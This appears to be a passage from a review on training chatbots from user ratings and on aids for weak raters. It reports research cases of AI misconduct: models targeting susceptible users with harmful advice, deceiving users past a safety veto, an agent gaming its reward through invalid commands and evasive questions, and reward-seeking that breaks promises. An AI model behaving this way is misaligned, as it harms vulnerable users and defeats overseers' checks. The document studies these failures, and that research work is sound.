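
In those first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. This is least realistic for therapy conversations, since many people with a gambling problem want help to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed susceptible users, whose profiles implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, with users whose profiles implied independence. The susceptible users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately.

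In a run with 10% susceptible users, the researchers gave the chatbot two profiles of the same invented man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. The chatbot told him to take a small dose to get through the week when his profile described him as dependent on its guidance, but warned him about relapsing when the profile described him as open to other ways of handling stress.

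Even a small minority of susceptible users can affect what a model learns if the model can identify them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply gains one rating point with them and loses one with anybody else. Giving it to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it, but giving it only to susceptible users changes the average by +0.02, so training would favour it. For any one user, the harmful reply raises the expected rating if the chance that they are susceptible is above one half. If some phrase is 100 times as common in susceptible users' profiles as in other users', seeing it raises that chance from 2% to 67%.

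A chatbot can learn to target susceptible users through a cue unrelated to gullibility. In one variant with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to mislead the people who liked red. In another, the opening situations were identical, and the chatbot could tell users apart only from their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest, so its mistakes also affected careful users.

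The 2% result may depend partly on how the researchers picked training examples. Two per cent of 160 conversations is about three. If all three earned top ratings, they would make up 30% of the 10 positive examples, 15 times their share of the users. Real thumbs-ups could have a similar effect, since most people never press the button and those who do may be unusually pleased.

Williams and colleagues also had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training had rewarded only the replies, yet the reasoning had shifted to fit them. However, the test instructions pressed the chatbot very hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

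### Why averages and standard tests miss it

If 2% of users are susceptible and a chatbot harms all of them but nobody else, 98% of its conversations look fine. Its average harm score rises by at most 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 10. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and may dismiss one or two as accidents.

Standard tests are even less likely to detect the problem because they contain none of the cues. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Even models trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original, so targeting can't fully explain the result. The sycophancy benchmarks use quiz questions and requests for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics,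 and a model can do well on those while encouraging a gambler.

A developer is more likely to catch the behaviour by checking replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to check such replies, it detected open encouragement and political flattery but often missed subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

### Two remedies that partly worked

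As a first remedy, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. These examples came from two public collections of human judgements about harmless replies and made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

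The second was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations chosen for training and removed the harmful ones. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm score. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot deceived them by casting doubt on the trip instead. For instance, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The vetoing model had access to the failed booking, and its instructions named hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. The new deception is harder for users to discover, because a traveller with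 a false confirmation finds out at the airport, while someone talked out of a trip may never learn that the tool had failed.

In therapy talk and politics, the veto removed most of the openly harmful examples. The chatbot still learned to produce openly harmful replies from the borderline examples that remained.

### When safety training holds

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, asked which models are most at risk. They trained 11 models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the users were susceptible. A Llama model again supplied the ratings, while a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how far each reply exploited the user, from 1 to 10. Their main measure was

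harm gap = average score with susceptible users − average score with other users

and they recorded the largest gap that each model reached during training. Three human raters, the researchers themselves, scored 150 replies without seeing the model's scores, and it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another.

The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, across the 11 models. A negative number in the first two columns means that larger or more capable models exploited susceptible users less. In the last column, it means that models with safer scores on a standard sycophancy test exploited these users less.

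| Setting | Model size and harm gap | General ability and harm gap | Safe sycophancy score and harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
| Politics | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Larger models were therefore safer in therapy talk and more dangerous in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only after the researchers also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at picking up hints, such as a tone that seeks approval, and using them to earn a higher rating.

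In therapy conversations, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The feedback training method may help explain this protection. It compared five replies to the same message and reinforced the better ones, so it could strengthen only behaviour the model already produced. Williams and colleagues instead used KTO on extremes picked from 160 different conversations, where one rare harmful reply could have more influence.

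The protection didn't always last and couldn't always be predicted. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no harm gap for the first half of training, then developed a larger gap than the smallest models. Gaps before training didn't reliably predict gaps afterwards. Of seven standard safety tests, only the sycophancy test predicted them well, mainly in the advice setting. With only eleven models, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between model families, and all eleven are much smaller than today's leading models. Half the users in the experiment were susceptible, so it also doesn't show whether safety training would protect susceptible users if they made up only 2% of the total.

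### Can a language model play an uncritical user?

Both experiments used language models as raters, which don't share all human rating habits. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the simple yes/no question produced between 31% and 203% more answers rejecting the first option than the neutral question did. GPT-4o rejected it 37% of the time with the neutral wording and 63% with the yes/no wording. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

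In English, the models apparently leaned towards rejecting the statement under either wording. This fits the published counts better than Braun's conclusion that they lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral questions, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" version 2,129 times. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency required. Another possibility is that the neutral question inflated support for the first option by always naming it first. Neither this effect nor a lean towards rejection resembles human acquiescence.

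Models also differ in which answer they favor. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on logic questions containing words like "probably" and "might". Most had a fixed preference, some for "yes" and others for "no".

Simulated users can be too positive when they give feedback on a whole task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated feedback uniformly more positive. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that AI agents looked worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately hard ones when tested with simulated users than with people in the United States. Simulators trained for the purpose may do better. Across 909 conversations about mathematics and writing, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*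 (2026) found that ratings from models trained to imitate users followed real people's ratings more closely than ratings from models told to act as users.

A general lean towards "yes" or "no" matters little for Williams and colleagues' result. They trained on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and adding a point to every rating would not have changed which conversations those were. In the model of a single rater, their susceptible users have a large *c*, because encouragement raises their ratings, rather than a high *a*, the readiness to approve of anything. Manipulating a user who approves of every reply would not improve a chatbot's ratings, since honest advice gets the same thumbs-up.

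The more serious weakness is that the researchers wrote this liking for encouragement into the simulated users. The experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how many real people rate this way. Some surely do, since Cheng and colleagues' participants rated replies that took their side more highly. Real thumbs data for Claude also suggest this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. These drew a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than conversations in general, and the pattern held across subject areas. That is a correlation among people who chose to rate, and it doesn't show that they liked the disempowering part.

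### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a similar fault to which real users' ratings probably contributed. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days later, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

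A safeguard can lose its effect in this way without anybody removing it. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus *w* times the predicted user rating, and a flattering reply has a primary score 0.3 lower than an honest reply but a predicted rating 1 point higher. The flattering reply receives the higher total reward whenever *w* is above 0.3.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and appeared to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of reaction it had used in training. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not specifically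 report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said that it would:

- treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
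- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testing by hand
- let volunteers try some versions before release
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback.

The accounts don't establish how much the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It gave no comparison between versions trained with and without that signal.

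### Hearts, farewells and code

Meta ran such a comparison, using heart emojis instead of thumbs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "love" reaction. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only how much this prediction counted relative to scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million real messages.

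| Weight on predicted love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The method achieved its immediate aim, and the predictor's average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions. But users often sent a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version trained with the greatest weight on love reactions sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

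Love reactions are very rare, and the 28% rise took them from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies, so reactions to a tiny minority of replies changed the tone for everyone. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The predictor tended to give low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. The smaller gain of 9.7% has a published margin of about 1% to 19%, and the true margin is probably wider because the calculation treats messages from the same user as independent.

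Two Meta projects succeeded by the company's own measures. In the first, Han and colleagues preferred the version with the smaller weight, which raised love reactions with a modest downside and showed no repeated goodbyes. In the second, on AI characters, Nie and colleagues reported sustained engagement gains between January 2024 and April 2025, despite the setback with the twelfth version.

Training on live reactions has a clearer success in programming, where users can soon see whether a suggestion is useful. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the reaction is a programmer's decision to accept or ignore code suggested by the Cursor editor. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

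0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless that chance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger proportion of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer useless ones to ignore.

Cursor later applied live feedback to Composer, an agent that edits code, and could release a new version every five hours. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The agent also found two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead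 of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. This is plausible when the fault makes a program crash, but other faults are harder to spot. Cursor discovered that its agent was asking too many clarifying questions by monitoring how often it made edits, and each question may have seemed reasonable to the user who received it. Users asking about nitrate or a quarrel are even less likely to notice a fault.

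Failures on companion apps may have been much more serious. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They suggest a connection, but nobody has shown that this training caused the chatbots' replies.

### Siding with the grader

In all these cases, a model could learn which replies earn approval without representing who gives it. A more capable model might learn more generally to work out what the grader wants and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader and the developers want the same thing.

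Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. The test resembles Dell and colleagues' experiment with two phones in Bangalore, which changed only which video the interviewer seemed to favour.

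They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version followed whatever it had learned about the grader, even though its developers wanted the opposite in both cases. Across 14 programming tests, the grader's average influence also grew during training when the choice was a harmless matter of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of other authorities changed little. In a separate comparison, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary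 version.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The invented documents could still have made one side more persuasive in ways the researchers missed, and they measured only programming tasks with an automatic grader. They did not test a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups, though they suggest that such a model might be most sensitive to approval in conversation.

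A model that had learned only to repeat rewarded phrases would say "bye" too often, as Meta's did. A reward-seeking model could instead adapt its answers to what it believed each grader could check. If it believed a grader couldn't check chemistry, it could give that grader a convincing false answer about nitrate and give a chemist a correct one.

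## Helping weak raters judge better

A model gains less by misleading people about chemistry if they can check its claims. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that help people supervise models on tasks they couldn't judge unaided, usually by having other AI systems do part of the checking. In the model of a single rater, these methods are meant to raise β, so that approval follows quality more closely.

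### Supervising a model that knows more

To find out whether an aid works, researchers need to know which answers are right, and on the hardest tasks nobody knows. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model without expert help, and experts mark the result at the end. The accountant at the well, for example, would use an aid to decide whether to trust the chatbot on nitrate, and a chemist would then mark her decision.

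Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which participants' only aid was talking with the model. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Half answered specialised exam questions, and half answered questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. They used an answer key instead of experts.

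| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People talking with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together beat either alone, but the study's design favored that result. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which no real supervisor would. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the model without help, so each column covers only four people. On the exam, the answers those four were collectively most certain about were right only 81% of the time.

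Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that people did worse on exam questions when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect people were using a simple strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This strategy raises accuracy as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it involves no checking and will stop working as models learn more.

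They then ran a test in which this strategy would gain little. They asked 192 online participants about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model had already answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking with the model. Accepting the model's original answer every time would have scored 75%.

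Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model changed its answer during the chat. In 40, about a fifth of all the model's errors, the person noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or worked out the answer from them. People would have fewer such chances to find the right answer if the model's mistakes were consistent.

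### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. The judge then doesn't have to find the flaw in an answer, because the opposing debater has an incentive to point it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) staged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. One was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The first debater said the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The second said the government had only paid for exploratory research, then abandoned it. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The first debater brought up Concorde, which entered service in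 1976, while the second argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge couldn't look anything up, but a judge who remembered Concorde could now settle the question.

Earlier results depended on what the debaters could see. According to Carro and colleagues' history, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge, and debate then worked better than a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters also helped in this situation, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge new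 facts, such as verified quotations.

Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants could question the AI systems, which had reference sources to cite. Carro and colleagues asked about ten little-known technologies, and each person judged only one case.

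| Experiment | Aid | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The larger gain in the table is less impressive than it looks because the 92 people who saw a debate started below chance and had more room to improve. With so few people, their final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing, or from the other group's 48.8%. The changes of mind are better evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. After hearing from the single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. The adviser also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale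 without improving accuracy.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the correct answer still had it at the end in only 49% of sessions when an adviser argued against them. When an adviser argued for the correct answer against a mistaken judge, 75% switched to it. The judges could partly tell good arguments from bad, but a wrong adviser could still mislead many of them.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, because a judge who always trusted it would score 50%. Real chatbots give the answer their own reasoning supports, and trusting them usually works. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method did better than people who simply consulted a modern model. In their own chat experiment, the half of participants who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was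 wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

### Critiques written by AI

A critique is a simpler aid than a debate. A model lists the faults in an answer, and the person decides whether they are real. This helps because checking a specific objection is often easier than finding it. The farmer may not think to ask what happens to nitrate in boiling water. But if the farmer reads in a critique that nitrate stays behind, as salt does when seawater boils dry, he or she can judge the comparison from experience.

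OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in programs, shows the limits of this help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2024 results. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critic models that report more faults also tend to report more that don't exist.

Scientific peer review offers a small example of a critique influencing its readers. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The new ratings are much closer together, but this may only be because all four people had read the same list of faults. One of them went back to the manuscript and worried that the critique was biased. A developer who measured rating quality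 by agreement between raters would have counted the critique as a success.

Experts may be less easily steered. In 2026, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added AI reviews to its human ones. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but found them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Only 13.8% said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. These respondents were researchers reading about their own field, so they could notice technical errors that a weak rater would miss while seeing the same thoroughness.

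### Breaking an answer into claims

Another way to help raters is to split an answer into parts small enough to check. The sentence "Boiling well water kills bacteria and removes nitrate" makes two claims, the first true and the second false. A rater who judges the whole sentence may approve it because the familiar half is right, but one who sees the claims separately has to look for evidence on nitrate.

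Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an assistant that does this with sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It picks out exact quotations.
4. It reasons about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence.

The AI system judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. Individual online raters, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI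 decide the high-confidence cases and gave the rest to people.

They then tested showing those people different parts of the AI assistant's work. On the difficult sentences, accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without any, a difference that could be due to chance.

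Showing the reasoning and verdicts as well raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Whether such help pays off depends on

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

where p is how often the AI is right. The gain here is 86 − 71.3 = 14.7 points and p is 0.605, so a loss of about 23 points on the other sentences would cancel it out. Raters who saw two full arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate, did no better than unaided ones. Jain and colleagues suspect that the sheer amount of text put them off.

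Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes by people who had seen the quotations gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate in that round, so an aid that suits beginners can make experienced raters perform worse.

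### Rubrics that carry an expert's knowledge

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, which an expert writes and somebody else applies. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes using a rubric at the investment company Vanguard to train a small model to turn questions into better search queries. Judging these queries takes specialist knowledge, so experts graded about 100 rewritten queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. Their explanations became four criteria, such as whether the new query kept the original meaning and the important names. A language model then scored queries on each criterion, and the researchers checked its scores against expert grades before using the scores in training.

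The final score is a weighted average:

score = Σ w × s / 2

where s is the score on a criterion (0, 1 or 2), w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a chemist wrote a rubric for the well-water question, with a weight of 0.6 for saying that boiling leaves nitrate in the water, 0.3 for warning about babies and 0.1 for clarity. The friendly false answer would get 0, 0 and 2, for a score of 0.1. A correct but clumsy answer with no warning would get 2, 0 and 1, for a score of 0.65. The farmer can't judge the chemistry but can tell whether an answer says that boiling leaves nitrate behind, so the rubric has turned a question about chemistry into one about reading.

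This works only when the expert has foreseen the question. A general criterion such as "the answer is accurate" still leaves the judgment to the weak rater. Rubrics also don't settle disagreements between experts, since the three psychiatrists disagreed even with a shared scoring guide. At Vanguard, a reward that combined the rubric with an automatic measure of search results improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% over simpler rewards. Not all of this improvement came from expert knowledge, because the simpler rewards often gave every attempt at a question the same score, which left the model nothing to learn from.

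### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong training relies on the student model to surpass its supervisor instead of improving the supervisor. Burns and colleagues (2024) studied whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the methods that researchers have assessed by sandwiching. The weak model stands in for the human rater, and researchers compare the student with the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap.

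A student model can surpass its supervisor because it has already learned a good deal in pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Suppose a supervisor labels answers as right or wrong and makes random mistakes on 30% of them. A strong model can't predict those mistakes, so it still fits the labels best by judging the answers correctly.

A supervisor could also make the same number of mistakes by approving every polished answer and rejecting every plain one. A student that learns the truth would then match 70% of the labels, while one that learns to look for polish would match all of them, so training favours polish. The strong model may be able to tell that boiling leaves nitrate in the water and still be trained to say otherwise because its supervisor approves that answer. Weak-to-strong training therefore works better with raters who guess than with raters who share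 a bias.

### What the aids assume about the judge

Bowman and colleagues define the non-experts in a sandwiching test as people who lack some knowledge or skill but are "well aligned", meaning they understand the task and want to do it well. A rater who wants to please, or who approves of everything, doesn't fit this description and may simply agree with the aid too.

To see the difference, add the aid's verdict to the model of a single rater, so that the log-odds of approval become

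a + βq + cx + dv

where v is 1 if the aid supports the answer and −1 if it objects, and d is the weight the rater gives to that verdict. An aid that helps people understand raises β, and one that they merely obey raises d. Take someone with β = 0, d = 2 and no other leanings, and an aid that is right 90% of the time. This person will approve of about 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which looks like good judgement. But if the aid makes the same mistake about nitrate as the chatbot, the person will approve of the false answer 88% of the time.

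Deferring to the aid may raise accuracy, as it would have for the people who chatted about law and Lojban. But the rating then adds no information beyond the aid's output, which the developer could have recorded directly.

An acquiescent rater who is asked "Do you agree with this objection?" will accept a false critique as readily as a true one. Debates, like other forced choices, avoid this problem, but whichever debater sounds more confident or speaks last can still sway the rater. Carro and colleagues had their debaters argue simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges favour the second speaker.

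Motivated adults can also defer to a model. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online, after reading an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of the freelancers also received a list of checking questions written by the same model, but they did no better (73% correct, compared with 74%). Experts thought only about 40% of the checking questions would be useful to a beginner. Ten other people who worked without any AI answer were also right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

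The experiments offer only a few direct comparisons between kinds of judge:

- **Reasoning skill.** In the chat experiment, people who were better with numbers were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), but this did not hold up as a predictor once the researchers accounted for other factors.
- **Language.** Among the freelancers, native-level English made no significant difference overall, though it went with better answers in the smaller of two groups.
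- **Prior beliefs.** Debate helped people with mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19 about equally, by 7 points each.
- **Confidence.** In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who were less sure beforehand gained slightly more from debate, but the difference could be chance.

In the experiment with emissions figures, people who viewed AI favourably accepted more of its errors. This is the closest evidence on trust in AI, but the experiment didn't test an aid to help raters judge better.

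The judges in all these experiments were adults who read English well enough for paid online work, and Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English. The results don't show how the ten-year-old or the farmer would do. A 600-word debate is a lot for a new reader, and a helper who read it aloud could slant it. People with less schooling might be more likely to accept a critique that sounds expert, or more likely to distrust it. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people of different ages and levels of schooling true or false critiques of the same answers. If an aid only made people obedient, they would follow false critiques as often as true ones.

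Until someone does this, the safest designs limit raters' opportunity to defer to the AI. One is to show quotations without a verdict. Another is to ask raters for their own judgement before showing them any AI advice, which earlier studies cited by Jain and colleagues found can reduce over-reliance.

### Replacing the weak rater

A developer can also replace weak raters with an AI judge. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to choose between answers, in place of human votes. Fatigue and fear of giving offence don't affect the model's choices, and outsiders can read and criticise the principles, which they can't do with the private standards of thousands of users. An AI judge can also be more accurate than ordinary raters, as the fact-checking system was.

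AI judges' errors are harder to notice, partly because the judges agree with one another. Gehrmann had several models decide whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Yet no model matched the human labels in more than 74% of cases, and an older, smaller model trained on such labels followed them more closely. The human labels also contain mistakes, so some of the AI judges' apparent errors may be correct judgments.

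Aids don't reliably improve AI judges either. In Carro and colleagues' tests without instructed bias, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to set rewards for training, and Carro and colleagues report that it found a benefit only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge. The same paper cites tests of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. When researchers train models through debate, some debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

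Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become better on average. AI can be strong across a field and still fail on particular problems within it. A capable model might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Part of what people want is also for humans to make the decisions, since their values change and a model can't settle new questions of value without asking them. Human judgement therefore moves to other stages, such as writing the principles, labelling examples for the AI judge to learn from, and checking its verdicts. At Vanguard, this took about 100 expert grades rather than a rating for every answer.

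Those checks depend on the judgment of the people who make them, and even experts can judge badly. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experts to predict which of two versions of a web page had done better in real trials with users. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.53), but they were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Panels of AI judges failed in the same way. A developer who had validated the AI judge against these experts would have found that the two agreed, even though neither did better than guessing. Only the trial results showed the error. Advice about boiling well water can be tested similarly, by measuring nitrate in a laboratory before and after boiling, but advice about a quarrel has no such test.

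## How much of this feedback can be used, and for what

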